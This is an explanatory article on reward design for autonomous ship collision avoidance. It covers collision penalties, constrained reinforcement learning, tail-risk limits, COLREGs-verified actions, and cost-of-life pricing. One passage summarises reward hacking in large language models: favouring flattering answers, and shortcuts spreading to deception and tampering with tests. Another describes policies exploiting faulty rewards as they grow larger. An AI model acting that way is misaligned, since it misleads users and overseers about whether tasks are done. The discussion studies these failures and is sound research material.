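A single penalty is also the same for every collision, however severe. EMSA counted only 51 very serious casualties among 2,659 casualties and incidents in 2024, and over the past decade more than half happened in ports and other internal waters. A scrape at the berth should carry a smaller penalty than a sinking. According to Abouelazm and colleagues, some driving rewards account for severity by increasing the penalty with the square of the impact speed.

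### Whether a large penalty keeps the ship in port

Such large penalties can teach a policy not to move. An untrained policy collides often, so it correctly learns that sailing scores worse than staying in port, and it may never practise enough to become safe. If it collides on 40% of voyages and the penalty is 184,000 points, it loses an average of 73,600 points per voyage to collisions, while a ship in port loses nothing.

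Overcautious boats have timed out or left the test area in simulation, although the cause was a penalty for closeness, not a large collision penalty. Knox and colleagues say the designer can avoid overcaution by starting from a reasonably good policy, or by raising the collision penalty in stages as the policy improves. The smaller early penalties are a temporary form of shaping, and training ends with the true penalty.

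The formula for *C* shows how fast the penalty can rise. This table gives the largest penalty at which sailing still scores at least as well as staying in port, again assuming the ship earns 20 points for arriving.

| Current collision rate | Largest penalty |
|---|---|
| 40% | 30 |
| 10% | 180 |
| 1% | 1,980 |
| 0.1% | 19,980 |
| 1 in 9,200 | 184,000 |

Raising the penalty in stages answers the objection in principle, but Knox and colleagues don't test this approach. The last stages would be difficult. A team would need about 27,600 simulated voyages without a collision to be 95% confident that a policy collides on fewer than one voyage in 9,200. Collisions in these stages would also be so rare, and penalized so heavily, that the network that estimates returns would have trouble learning from them.

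### Misweighting and more capable policies

A reward can pass the indifference check and still give its other terms the wrong weights. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, call this *misweighting* and illustrate it with road traffic. Suppose the true goal combines short commutes with gentle acceleration, which reduces carbon emissions. If a reward includes both terms but puts too little weight on acceleration, it penalises emissions too lightly. A ship's reward has the same fault if its fuel weight is too small.

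Misweighting is different from using the wrong measure, such as average traffic speed instead of commute time. A ship's reward makes this mistake if it scores the ship on pointing towards port instead of arriving on time. A reward can also measure the right thing in too few places. A city that monitors speeds only on highways may push congestion onto local streets, and a reward that counts emissions only near the coast may lead a ship to burn more fuel offshore.

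Pan and colleagues trained neural networks of different sizes on nine faulty rewards in four simulated settings, including road traffic and an epidemic, and scored the resulting policies by the true reward. For five of the nine rewards, the true score fell as the networks grew, and in four of those cases the policy's behaviour changed suddenly at a certain size.

The clearest example involves cars joining a highway. Small networks learned to merge the car they controlled by slightly slowing the others. Larger networks stopped it on the ramp, which raised the average speed because the cars on the highway, which outnumbered the merging cars, no longer had to slow down. The stopped car never arrived, so the average commute became longer. The reward used average speed in place of commute time, so the problem wasn't misweighting.

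In these experiments, a wrong weight lowered the true score in one of four cases as the networks grew, while a wrong measure lowered it in three of four. Giving too little weight to acceleration did no harm, but giving too little to lane changes caused a sudden drop in the true score. A third misweighted reward, for a video game, did no harm in larger networks but lowered the true score when training ran longer. With so few cases, this is only weak evidence that a wrong weight is safer than a wrong measure.

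A reward that works with one policy may therefore fail with a more capable one. Finer control over actions had a similar effect in the traffic simulator, where the true score fell while the score used in training stayed about the same. A designer who let the policy control the engine as well as the rudder of Zhao, Yu and Fu's simulated tanker would need to test the same reward again.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reviews similar problems in large language models. In *reward hacking*, a model raises its score without doing what its designers wanted. Stronger optimisation can favour long or flattering answers over good ones, and shortcuts learned on one task can spread to deception and tampering with tests. A ship's controller is unlikely to deceive anyone, but a good training algorithm is enough for it to exploit a faulty score.

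### Objectives with no term, and objectives with two

Leaving an outcome out of the reward gives it a weight of zero. The reward of Zhang and colleagues has no term for several effects of a ship on its surroundings, including:

- wash, the waves that can damage riverbanks and moored boats
- underwater noise
- collisions with whales
- delays to other ships

In the crossing example, the own ship loses about 4 minutes and 0.1 tonnes of fuel if it turns and accepts the delay. If it holds its course and an identical target ship has to turn instead, that ship loses a similar amount of time and fuel, but the own ship's reward doesn't change. A policy trained on this reward has a small incentive to make others give way.

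The fuel term covers some missing objectives by accident, since slower ships usually make less noise and wash. But it can also work against others. A 12-mile detour around a whale feeding ground adds an hour and a tonne of fuel at 12 knots, so without a whale term, the detour only lowers the reward.

Adding a term for every side effect creates more weights to choose. One alternative is a general penalty for changing the surroundings, but Knox and colleagues warn that this can cause the same problems as reward shaping, because the penalty is a proxy for the outcomes that matter.

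The opposite mistake is to count one outcome twice. Suppose the example ship has only 18 hours to cover its 240 miles, and each hour of lateness costs the operator as much as 2 tonnes of fuel. The best speed is 12 knots, which burns 20 tonnes and gets the ship in two hours late. If the designer also adds a penalty worth 2 tonnes for every hour at sea to discourage the same delay, the total penalty for each late hour becomes 4 tonnes, and the best speed under this reward rises to 13.3 knots. The ship then arrives on time but burns 24.7 tonnes, which is 4.7 tonnes more fuel to avoid a delay that would have cost the operator the equivalent of 4 tonnes.

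The fuel, time and progress terms also overlap in less obvious ways. Generators burn fuel for as long as the ship is at sea, so a fuel term that includes them also penalises time. If they burn 0.1 tonnes an hour and the time penalty already covers that fuel, an hour that should be penalised as 2 tonnes of fuel is penalised as 2.1. This raises the best speed by less than 2%, so it is probably not worth fixing. A discounted progress reward can matter more, because it also favours speed.

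*Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* uses a reward with overlapping terms. At each step, it rewards progress and penalises heading error, control effort and departures from a set speed. A ship that heads straight for its goal at the set speed scores well on progress, heading and speed at once. Turning away for another vessel can therefore lower all three scores, unless the designer suspends some of those terms during encounters, as this paper does for heading.

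Knox and colleagues suggest removing an overlap by giving the shared outcome its own term or keeping it in only one of the existing terms. For a ship, one term could cover all the fuel burned and another all the costs of late arrival. The designer would then define any progress reward separately and use it only for shaping.

### Tuning by trial and error

Many of these faults remain because designers judge a reward by the policy it produces. All eight autonomous-driving teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had started with a weighted sum and changed its weights or terms until they were satisfied with the trained policy.

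Adjusting the reward weights also compensates for the training method. Suppose a ship still sails too fast after a short training run because it hasn't yet learned to save fuel. The designer doubles the fuel weight, and the speed looks right. A longer run with the same weight then produces a ship that sails too slowly. Tuning can also bias comparisons between algorithms, because the reward suits the algorithm the team used to tune it. Zhang and colleagues compare four algorithms on one reward but don't explain how they chose its weights, so readers can't rule out this bias.

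Knox and colleagues consider trial and error acceptable when a designer tunes a shaping reward that is separate from the true one, or changes the true reward after a test reveals something new about what people want. Larsen and colleagues changed their risk index after they saw the own ship crossing ahead of others, which arguably fits the second case. It is harder to justify adjusting 20 constants until the test runs look right, as Meyer and colleagues did in 2020.

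Language models can now automate this tuning. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a model writes a reward, a program trains a policy on it, and the model revises the reward based on the results. Later rounds brought smaller gains, probably because most of the rewards were weighted sums and the revisions mainly changed the weights.

Higher scores didn't always mean better behaviour. Nine of 67 policies for walking or crawling robots earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reference reward, but human raters judged all nine unnatural. A simulated care robot scored well at scratching a patient's itch but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with over 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. In separate tests on robot hands, *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) found that 10.4% of the rewards written by one system and 4.7% of those by another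 led policies to score highly while failing the task.

Watching the policy doesn't reliably catch such failures. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, ratings from video agreed fairly well with the benchmark on simple robot-arm tasks (correlation 0.78), but much less on the care tasks (0.36), where success depends on forces a viewer can't see. Plotted ship tracks have the same limitation because they don't show how much fuel a ship burned.

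## Constraints and priorities instead of weights

Designers often tune weights to hit a target they could have stated at the start. An operator may want the ship in port within 20 hours but can't easily tell that this corresponds to a time weight of 2 tonnes of fuel per hour. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer states the limit and the algorithm finds the weight needed to meet it.

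### The constrained decision process

A *constrained Markov decision process* adds one or more costs to the states, actions and rewards of ordinary reinforcement learning. A cost is a number that the simulator returns at every step alongside the reward, such as the time elapsed or the minutes spent within half a mile of another ship. The policy π has to solve

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c,i}(\pi)\le d_i \;\text{ for every cost } i,$$

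where $J_r$ is the average return, $J_{c,i}$ is the average total of cost *i* over a voyage, and $d_i$ is its limit. Staying far below a limit earns nothing extra.

In the 240-mile example voyage, the reward is minus the fuel burned, and time at sea is limited to 20 hours. The problem is to choose the speed $v$, in knots, that minimises $20(v/12)^2$ subject to $240/v \le 20$. Fuel use rises with speed, so the ship should sail at 12 knots, the slowest speed the limit allows. A learning algorithm is not given these formulas and must find the answer from simulated voyages.

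### The Lagrangian method, step by step

The Lagrangian method turns the limit into a penalty whose weight changes during training. With a multiplier λ, which is never negative, the policy maximises

$$J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

Training repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy on a batch of voyages and record rewards and costs separately.
2. Improve the policy on reward minus λ times cost, as if λ were an ordinary weight.
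3. Compare the average cost with the limit.
4. Raise λ if the cost is over the limit and lower it if there is slack: $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d))$.

The number η sets how far the multiplier λ moves in each round. On the example voyage, λ is in tonnes of fuel per hour, and the best speed for a given λ is the cube root of 864λ, as in the weighted sum. The table starts from λ = 1 with η = 0.1 and assumes the policy reaches the best speed in every round.

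| Round | Multiplier λ | Speed | Time at sea | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 9.5 knots | 25.2 h | 5.2 h |
| 2 | 1.52 | 11.0 knots | 21.9 h | 1.9 h |
| 3 | 1.71 | 11.4 knots | 21.1 h | 1.1 h |
| 5 | 1.88 | 11.8 knots | 20.4 h | 0.4 h |
| 10 | 1.99 | 12.0 knots | 20.0 h | 0.0 h |

The multiplier settles at 2 tonnes per hour, which gives the same voyage as a weighted sum with *k* = 2. It also measures how much fuel a later deadline would save, which is about 2 tonnes for one more hour near the 20-hour limit.

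Wang, Tao and Liu (2026), in *Power-Budgeted Underwater Vehicle Control via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, add these steps to PPO. They train one network to predict future reward and another to predict future cost, then improve the policy using the reward advantage minus λ times the cost advantage. If there are several limits, each can have its own multiplier. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for rules written in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "until". The same approach could give each COLREGs rule its own multiplier.

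### When a limit and a weight give different results

Suppose the task changes and the ship has to cover 260 miles in the same 20 hours. With a fixed time weight of 2, the best speed is still 12 knots, so the ship arrives 1 hour 40 minutes late. If the designer retrains with the 20-hour limit, the multiplier rises to 2.54 and the speed to 13 knots. But the multiplier changes only during training, so a deployed policy won't adjust in this way to an unexpected head current.

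For a fixed task, constraints and weights usually give the same result. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) relies on *strong duality*, which means that under certain conditions the constrained problem has the same best value as the weighted problem with the right multiplier. A constraint therefore rarely makes a new trade-off available, but it saves the designer from searching for the weight.

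The exception is a tie between policies, as in the earlier example of the fuel saver (10 for fuel saving, 0 for clearance), the wide berth (0 and 10) and the compromise (4 and 4). Suppose the designer requires an average clearance score of at least 4. The fuel saver has the highest total reward when the multiplier is below 1, but it misses the requirement, and above 1 the highest is the wide berth, which saves no fuel. The multiplier therefore stays close to 1 while the policy keeps switching between these two. The best solution is to use the fuel saver on 60% of voyages and the wide berth on 40%, which averages 6 for fuel saving and 4 for clearance. If the designer wants a single policy for every voyage, the compromise is the best one that meets the requirement, but it doesn't have the highest total reward at any multiplier.

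*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a factory maximises profit under a carbon budget of 31.35. The exact optimal policy chooses at random between dirty and clean energy in one state and earns 186.4. A Lagrangian learner that always makes the same choice in a given state earned 178.4 on average, about 4% less, and emitted 28.4, which left part of the budget unused.

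### Power limits for underwater vehicles

Lagrangian training seems rare in research on collision avoidance between ships, and the closest marine example controls underwater vehicles. Wang, Tao and Liu compared three policies for each of three simulated vehicles on four tasks. The first policy had no energy term, the second had a fixed-weight reward for small thruster commands, and the third had a limit on average thruster power in watts. The table gives average power and success rate in three of the twelve cases.

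| Vehicle and task | No energy term | Fixed weight | Power limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight thrusters, following a spiral | 1,912 W, 99% | 2,243 W, 100% | 1,645 W, 100% |
| Tilting propellers, following a spiral | 2,378 W, 99% | 2,105 W, 97% | 834 W, 100% |
| Tilting propellers, holding position | 1,908 W, 71% | 2,029 W, 18% | 751 W, 56% |

The policy with a limit used the least power in all twelve cases, 14 to 65% less than the policy with no energy term. The fixed weight raised power in six of them. But the experiment changed both the method and the quantity it applied to. The fixed weight applied to the size of the commands, while the limit applied to power, and smaller commands don't always draw less power. A fixed weight on power might have done as well, and Wang and colleagues say that the method changes how a designer selects a trade-off, not which trade-offs are reachable. They also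 don't publish the power limits, so readers can't check whether the policies met them.

Work on surface ships has used constraints for simpler or different problems. *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026) tests learning under cost budgets on about 125,000 recorded ship trajectories. *Exchange Policy Optimization Algorithm for Semi-Infinite Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) plans a short route past an ecological reserve, with a separate pollution limit at every point on the map. A single limit on total pollution would let the ship release all of it inside the reserve.

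### Limits on averages and limits on the tail

Limits on averages have the same weakness over time as over space. A 20-hour limit on average voyage time allows half the voyages to take 19 hours and the other half 21. For a booked berth, the limit should apply to hours late, so early arrivals can't offset late ones.

The problem is worse for safety. Suppose a constraint limits the time spent within half a mile of another ship to an average of one minute per voyage. A policy meets this limit if the ship spends one minute that close on every voyage, but also if it stays clear on 99 voyages and spends 100 minutes that close on the hundredth.

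A *tail-risk limit* distinguishes these two policies because it applies to the average outcome of only the worst voyages. The usual measure is *conditional value at risk*, which averages over a chosen share of voyages, here the worst 5%.

| Policy | Average of all voyages | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute on every voyage | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| 100 minutes on one voyage in 100 | 1 minute | 20 minutes |

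Only the first policy meets a limit of 2 minutes on the worst 5% of voyages. To train with this limit, the algorithm estimates the number of minutes that 5% of voyages exceed and penalises only the minutes above that number. Most of the data then goes unused, because only 50 voyages in a batch of 1,000 fall in the tail. The limit also still applies to an average, which could hide a rare collision among ordinary close passes. If one voyage in 9,200 ends in a collision, the worst 5% contains at most one collision per 460 voyages.

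For a yes-or-no event such as a collision, a limit on the average is also a limit on the probability. But that probability is hard to measure. At a true rate of one collision in 9,200 voyages, about 90% of batches of 1,000 voyages contain no collision. The multiplier would drift down after each of these batches and jump after the rare batch that has one.

### Limits that conflict and multipliers that swing

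A designer can also set limits that no policy meets. On the example voyage, a 20-hour deadline and an 18-tonne fuel limit are incompatible, because the ship needs 20 tonnes to arrive on time. Both multipliers then keep rising until they reach the programmer's caps. The caps then act as fixed weights, so the designer has unintentionally set an exchange rate between time and fuel.

Traffic rules can conflict too. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, point out that a vessel may have to hold its course for one ship and turn for another, and that the COLREGs don't specify how to resolve this. In *Credibility-Aware Learning and Control for Safe USV Navigation under Perception Uncertainty*, a safety filter normally replaces the policy's action with the nearest one that meets every limit. In crowded encounters, a slack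 variable lets the filter relax the limits when needed, but at a penalty, which reintroduces a weight.

Even when the limits are compatible, the multiplier may not settle. If η is 0.8 instead of 0.1 on the example voyage, λ goes from 1 to 5.2, then to 0.8, then to 6.3, and the ship's speed swings between about 9 and 18 knots. The speed settles at 12 knots only if η is below about 0.6. Settling is harder in real training because the policy takes time to respond, and the multiplier keeps rising in the meantime.

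One remedy in the economics survey is a PID controller, a standard engineering device. It adjusts the multiplier using the current violation, the accumulated violation and the rate of change, so it can ease off before the cost reaches the limit. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes another approach, constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which restricts each policy update so that the cost can't increase by more than a small tolerance.

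### Strict priorities and thresholds

In a strict priority order, the designer ranks the objectives, for example safety first, then the COLREGs, then time, then fuel. A lower objective matters only when policies tie on every objective above it. This is appealing because it matches how people talk about safety, and because the designer does not have to set exchange rates between objectives, such as how many tonnes of fuel a near miss is worth.

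As with a literal "safety first" preference, the objection is that ties on higher objectives are so rare that lower ones may never count. In the crossing example, a ship that ranks clearance first would keep widening its detour to gain a few more metres of clearance, however late it arrived.

The standard solution is to set a threshold at each level and treat all options that meet it as equal at that level. The table shows the result of applying thresholds to the five responses in the crossing example. The ship could hold course, or it could turn or slow down and then either accept the delay or make up the lost time.

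| Priority | Requirement | Responses left |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Pass at least 1 mile away | Both turns and both slowdowns |
| Rules | Don't cross ahead | The same four |
| Time | Arrive on time | Turn or slow down, then catch up |
| Fuel | Burn the least | Turn, then catch up (20.2 t) |

If the time threshold allowed a five-minute delay, the ship would turn and accept the delay, burning 20.1 tonnes of fuel. Setting thresholds therefore also involves trade-offs, but thresholds are in miles and minutes, which a ship's master can judge more easily than reward points.

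Thresholds at each level resemble constraints, with the advantage that their order determines which limit to relax when they conflict. If time ranks above fuel, a ship that can't meet both a 20-hour deadline and an 18-tonne fuel limit meets the deadline and burns 20 tonnes. The drawback is that each threshold is a sharp cutoff. With a one-mile threshold, a pass at 0.99 miles fails while one at 1.01 miles succeeds, and the policy gains nothing from a wider pass, even if it would burn only one more kilogram of fuel. A small weight on extra clearance would fix this.

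Priorities work best for yes-or-no rules, where ties are common. Krasowski and Althoff rank the emergency rule above the duties to give way, which have equal rank. The duty to stand on comes last.

### Restricting the ship to verified actions

Krasowski and Althoff don't penalise rule violations until they become rare. They remove the actions that would break a rule before the policy chooses. Their simulated ship, a 175-metre container vessel, has about 50 actions, most of them combinations of acceleration and turning rate. Every ten seconds, a program works out which actions are allowed:

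- If the ships aren't on a collision course, all normal actions are allowed.
- If the own ship must stand on, it can only hold its course and speed.
- If it must give way, it can only begin a turn of at least 20 degrees, to starboard in a head-on or crossing encounter. The program simulates each manoeuvre, assuming that the target ship holds its course, and rejects any that doesn't resolve the collision risk.
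- If holding course could lead to a collision within three minutes, given every movement the target ship might make, an emergency controller takes over.

The policy then picks among the allowed actions to maximise an ordinary weighted reward, so the weights still determine how the ship behaves within the rules. Krasowski and Althoff trained ten policies of each type and tested them on constructed two-ship encounters. "Rule reward" means a policy with a COLREGs penalty in its reward.

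| Policy | Verified actions | Reached goal | Collided | Rule violations per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule reward | Never | 86.8% | 3.13% | 2.65 |
| Rule reward | Never | 90.7% | 2.85% | 2.24 |
| No rule reward | Only in testing | 44.0% | 0% | 0 |
| Rule reward | Only in testing | 47.6% | 0% | 0 |
| Rule reward | In training and testing | 86.3% | 0% | 0 |

The penalty reduced rule violations by only 15%, although a heavier weight might have reduced them further. Restricting the actions eliminated violations, but it lowered the success rate by about 4 percentage points and made the average run 19% longer. The restriction has to be in place from the start of training. Adding it afterwards roughly halved the success rate, probably because it put the ship in situations the policy had seldom practised.

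The zeros in the table are not equally well supported. Krasowski and Althoff prove that the allowed actions comply with their formal version of the COLREGs, assuming two power-driven ships in open water and perfect knowledge of the target's position. They don't prove that the ship never collides, because the COLREGs don't define the safest emergency manoeuvre. If all ten policies ran all 600 test encounters, zero collisions in 6,000 runs would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about one in 2,000. But the encounters were deliberately dangerous, so the rate per ordinary voyage should be much lower.

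On 49 encounters taken from real traffic off the United States, the restricted policy again had no collisions or violations and reached its goal 78.2% of the time, against 84.7% for the unrestricted policy with a rule reward. The unrestricted policy collided in 0.41% of runs, or about two in 490, which is too few collisions to tell which policy is safer.

*A COLREGs-Compliant Motion Planner for Autonomous Maneuvering of Marine Vessels* (Bergman, Ljungqvist and colleagues, 2020) describes a planner that uses no learning. It treats obstacle avoidance and the ship's physical limits as hard constraints, but treats the COLREGs as costs, along with energy use. In principle, a large enough energy saving could outweigh a COLREGs rule, which Krasowski and Althoff's design does not allow.

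### Training on encounters designed to break the rules

A team including Krasowski and Althoff later tried to improve compliance without restricting the actions. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* keeps the COLREGs as a weighted penalty but changes the encounters the policy trains on. In each round of training, a search program adjusts the target ship's movements to make the current policy break a give-way rule. The target ship must also obey the rules, so any violation is due to the policy. The program tries up to 320 variations for each of 16 new encounters, and the policy then trains on a pool of the latest 1,024 encounters.

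The program guides its search by measuring how close each run came to a violation, roughly in seconds, so it can distinguish a near violation from a comfortable pass. The ranges in the table cover three search methods.

| Test | Trained on random encounters | Trained on generated encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Random encounters: reached goal | 75% | 44–47% |
| Random encounters: obeyed the rule when one applied | 78% | 89–90% |
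| Generated encounters: obeyed the rule when one applied | 36% | 72–73% |

The training improves compliance, but the ship still breaks the rule in about one encounter in ten, and it reaches its goal far less often. The time limit may explain part of that drop. A run lasts 20 minutes, and the goal is typically about 10 kilometres away. Covering that distance takes almost 17 minutes at 10 metres per second, the highest speed the reward doesn't penalise, so a ship that makes a wide detour can easily run out of time.

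Changing the training encounters may also have changed the balance of the reward. If rule violations come up three times as often in training, their penalties make up a larger share of the average return, much as if the designer had raised their weight. A perfect learner would still choose the same action in any particular situation. But a network of limited size has to compromise between situations, and one trained mostly on dangerous encounters may become cautious in all of them. Neither policy has a guarantee, so the team suggests combining the trained policy with a safeguard that checks its actions at sea.

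### A risk critic that still uses weights

Some systems described as constrained still add their objectives together. In *COLERGs-constrained safe reinforcement learning for realising MASS's risk-informed collision avoidance decision making*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues add a risk score to the *critic*, the network that estimates how good each action is. They calculate the score from DCPA, TCPA and the target's speed. When the danger zones of two target ships overlap, the system treats them as a single obstacle and avoids both with one manoeuvre. In one simulated scenario, this shortened the avoidance search from 88 steps to 76.

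The system learns separate values for three goals (reaching the destination, avoiding collisions and efficiency), then combines them as

$$F = \omega_1 Q_1 + \omega_2 Q_2 + \omega_3 Q_3.$$

This is a weighted sum, so a high enough value for efficiency can offset a low one for safety. The published parameter settings don't include the three weights, and the objective has no fixed limit on collisions.

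The system avoided collisions in 91.3% of cases during training, and it searched 40% more efficiently than DQN, a standard learning algorithm, and 12% more efficiently than CPO. Search efficiency measures how quickly the system finds a route, so it isn't evidence of safer behaviour. The 91.3% figure includes early trial and error, so it poorly estimates the finished policy's safety. The tests also cover only two scenarios, one with four target ships and one with three. The comparison with CPO would be more useful to a designer if it included how often each finished policy collided in encounters it hadn't trained on.

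## Setting the weights from prices, rules and human judgement

Constraints need numbers just as weights do, so someone still has to decide how late a ship may arrive or how much extra fuel a wider pass is worth. Market prices and regulations supply some of these numbers. Designers can also try to infer them from how people sail or which of two voyages people prefer.

### Putting every term in money

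Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every term in the same currency, so that the designer can add them without choosing weights. The reward is the change in expected net profit across everyone the journey affects. Where an outcome has no market price, the designer estimates what people would pay for it. Knox and colleagues knew of no one who had trained a self-driving car this way, and offer the approach as a direction to explore.

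For the 240-mile example voyage, such a reward could be

$$r_t = c_A A_t - c_F F_t - c_T\,\Delta t - c_K K_t,$$

where $F_t$ is the fuel burned during the step in tonnes, Δ*t* is the step length in hours, and $A_t$ and $K_t$ equal 1 on arrival and in a collision. The four prices still act as weights, but each has a unit, and a shipping company can check most of them against its accounts.

The formula has no progress term. Knox and colleagues compare a car that always stops halfway with one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest. Both make the same average progress, but passengers would much prefer the second. Cargo left halfway is also of little use to the customer, so the formula should count the money on arrival and use any progress reward only as shaping.

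Very-low-sulphur fuel oil cost \$763.50 a tonne in Rotterdam on 2 November 2026, according to Ship & Bunker's *Singapore VLSFO Prices Above \$1,000/mt for the First Time Since March* (2026). The carbon price and the cost of delay used here are round assumptions. At \$90 per tonne of CO2, and with the emission factor for light fuel oil, carbon adds \$284 to each tonne of fuel, for a total of \$1,047. Delay costs \$24,000 a day, or \$1,000 an hour, the assumed value of what the ship could have earned elsewhere.

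An hour is then worth 1,000/1,047 = 0.96 tonnes of fuel, and the best-speed formula gives 9.4 knots. The table shows how the answer changes with the price of fuel and the share of emissions that carries a carbon price.

| Fuel and carbon price | Cost per tonne burned | Value of an hour | Best speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam, third quarter of 2025, no carbon price | \$485 | 2.06 t | 12.1 knots |
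| Rotterdam, November 2026, no carbon price | \$764 | 1.31 t | 10.4 knots |
| Rotterdam, half of emissions priced | \$905 | 1.10 t | 9.8 knots |
| Rotterdam, all emissions priced | \$1,047 | 0.96 t | 9.4 knots |
| Singapore, November 2026, no carbon price | \$1,003 | 1.00 t | 9.5 knots |

The 2025 price comes from Ship & Bunker's *Rotterdam Bunker Sales Down 24.9% in First Nine Months*. A policy trained on it would sail at 12.1 knots. At the November 2026 price with full carbon costs, that speed costs about \$2,800 (7%) more per voyage than 9.4 knots. The carbon assumption matters less, since each extra \$10 per tonne of CO2 slows the ship by only about 1%. Doubling the cost of delay would raise the best speed to 11.8 knots.

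At 9.4 knots, the ship arrives more than five and a half hours after its 20-hour deadline. It should keep to 12 knots only if each hour of lateness costs at least as much as two tonnes of fuel, which is \$2,094 an hour or about \$50,000 a day. A missed berth could easily cost that much, but the operator has to estimate the cost for each port call.

The manoeuvres in the crossing example can also be compared in dollars. Turning and accepting the delay costs about \$170, for four minutes and 0.1 tonnes of fuel. Slowing down and arriving 14 minutes late costs \$233 in time but saves about \$210 in fuel, so the extra clearance costs only about \$23. The fuel saving is this large because the ship was already sailing faster than its best speed. With a strict deadline, the 14 minutes would cost more.

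### How regulators price a death at sea

The collision price $c_K$ is harder to set, but maritime regulators have a method for part of it. When the IMO considers a new safety rule, it can use a procedure called Formal Safety Assessment. Analysts identify the hazards, estimate the risks, propose ways to reduce them, compare costs with benefits and then make recommendations. The comparison uses two ratios, the gross and net cost of averting a fatality:

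$$\text{GCAF} = \frac{\Delta C}{\Delta R}, \qquad \text{NCAF} = \frac{\Delta C - \Delta B}{\Delta R}.$$

Here Δ*C* is the cost of the measure, Δ*R* is the number of deaths it should prevent, and Δ*B* is its economic benefit, such as avoided damage. The traditional benchmark is \$3 million per death averted. Suppose wider passing distances cost a ship \$20,000 a year in fuel and time and prevent 0.005 deaths a year. The gross cost is \$4 million per death averted, which is above the benchmark. If the wider passes also avoid \$8,000 a year in damage, the net cost is \$2.4 million per death averted, which is below it.

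Other regulators use higher figures. Governments often use the *value of a statistical life*, which they derive from what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. The US Department of Transportation used \$11.6 million in 2020, according to Knox and colleagues.

To price a collision from these figures, a designer also needs to know how severe collisions are. Suppose 2% of collisions are very serious, about the share EMSA found among all casualties and incidents in 2024. Suppose also that each very serious collision kills five of 20 crew and does \$50 million of damage to ships, cargo and coast, and that every other collision costs \$500,000.

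| Value of a life | Average cost of a collision |
|---|---|
| \$3 million | \$1.79 million |
| \$11.6 million | \$2.65 million |

Almost quadrupling the value of a life raises the average cost by only about half, because deaths account for less than half of that cost. The assumed share of collisions that are very serious affects the average at least as much.

At \$1.79 million per collision, the \$170 turn pays for itself if it lowers the probability of a collision by more than about one in 10,400. The earlier rough estimate from casualty statistics was one collision in 9,200 voyages, counting every encounter on the voyage. Judging a single turn by that estimate would undervalue it, because the estimate describes ships whose crews do give way. The designer needs to know the risk if the ship holds its course, and recorded traffic contains little evidence of that.

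Weights set from prices alone can also allow far too much risk. If a completed voyage earns \$10,000 after fuel and time, sailing remains profitable until one voyage in 180 ends in a collision, which is about 50 times the estimated rate. At that rate, with 100 voyages a year, each crew member would have a one in 360 chance of dying in a collision each year.

Formal Safety Assessment guards against this by using limits as well as prices. Its indicative limit for crew is a one in 1,000 chance of death per year, and risk above that has to be reduced whatever the cost. Below the limit, the cost of averting a fatality determines which further measures are worthwhile. A designer could do the same by constraining the collision probability and pricing the remaining risk.

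### Objections to pricing lives and spills

Some people object to trading lives against fuel at all. The usual reply is that every ship that sails accepts some risk to save time or money, so the weights imply a price on life even if nobody states it. This reply is convincing, but it doesn't show that any particular price is right.

Willingness to pay depends on income, so a price based on the incomes of seafarers from poorer countries would be lower than one based on the incomes of passengers from richer countries, although the risk to each person is the same. A single international figure avoids this discrimination, but someone still has to choose which incomes it reflects.

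Another problem with using prices is that the people who bear the risk may not be the ones who benefit. If a container ship passes close to a fishing boat, the ship's owner saves fuel and the fishing crew faces most of the danger. Adding up everyone's gains and losses in money can justify the close pass even if nobody compensates the crew.

The damage from an oil spill is hard to value because some of it, such as dead seabirds or a damaged reef, has no market price, unlike clean-up and lost fishing income. The cost per tonne also depends on the type of oil, the distance from shore and the size of the spill, so a single price per tonne would be wrong for most spills.

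Breaking the COLREGs has no natural price. Knox and colleagues point out that legal penalties come in different units, such as fines and time lost in court, and leave out the harm to other people. If the reward penalised a violation only by the expected fine, the ship would ignore any rule that nobody enforces in mid-ocean. These rules therefore fit better as constraints than as weighted penalties.

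### Emissions rules in December 2026

Carbon prices and emission limits depend on where a ship sails and how large it is. The main rules generally apply to ships of 5,000 gross tons or more.

| Rule | Status | What it sets | How it enters a reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Emissions Trading System | In force | A market price on emissions | Higher fuel price |
| FuelEU Maritime | In force | A limit on emissions per unit of energy, with a penalty | Slightly higher price for fuel oil |
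| Carbon intensity rating | In force | An annual grade from A to E | Limit on a yearly ratio |
| IMO Net-Zero Framework | Not adopted | Nothing yet | None |

Under the EU Emissions Trading System, shipping companies have to buy an allowance for each tonne of emissions covered. The system covers all emissions on voyages between EU ports and half on voyages into or out of the EU. After a two-year phase-in, companies have to pay for all covered emissions from 2026. At the \$90 price assumed above, a tonne of fuel costs \$284 more between Marseille and Piraeus than between two Asian ports, so one fixed fuel weight can't suit both routes.

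FuelEU Maritime limits the greenhouse gases emitted per megajoule of energy, including those from producing the fuel. The limit has been 2% below the 2020 average since 2025 and falls to 80% below it in 2050. Ordinary fuel oil slightly exceeds the current limit, so burning it incurs a penalty of roughly €50 to €60 per tonne. This penalty would slow the example ship by about 2%. Sailing more slowly reduces the penalty but doesn't bring the ship within the limit, because the fuel still emits the same amount per megajoule.

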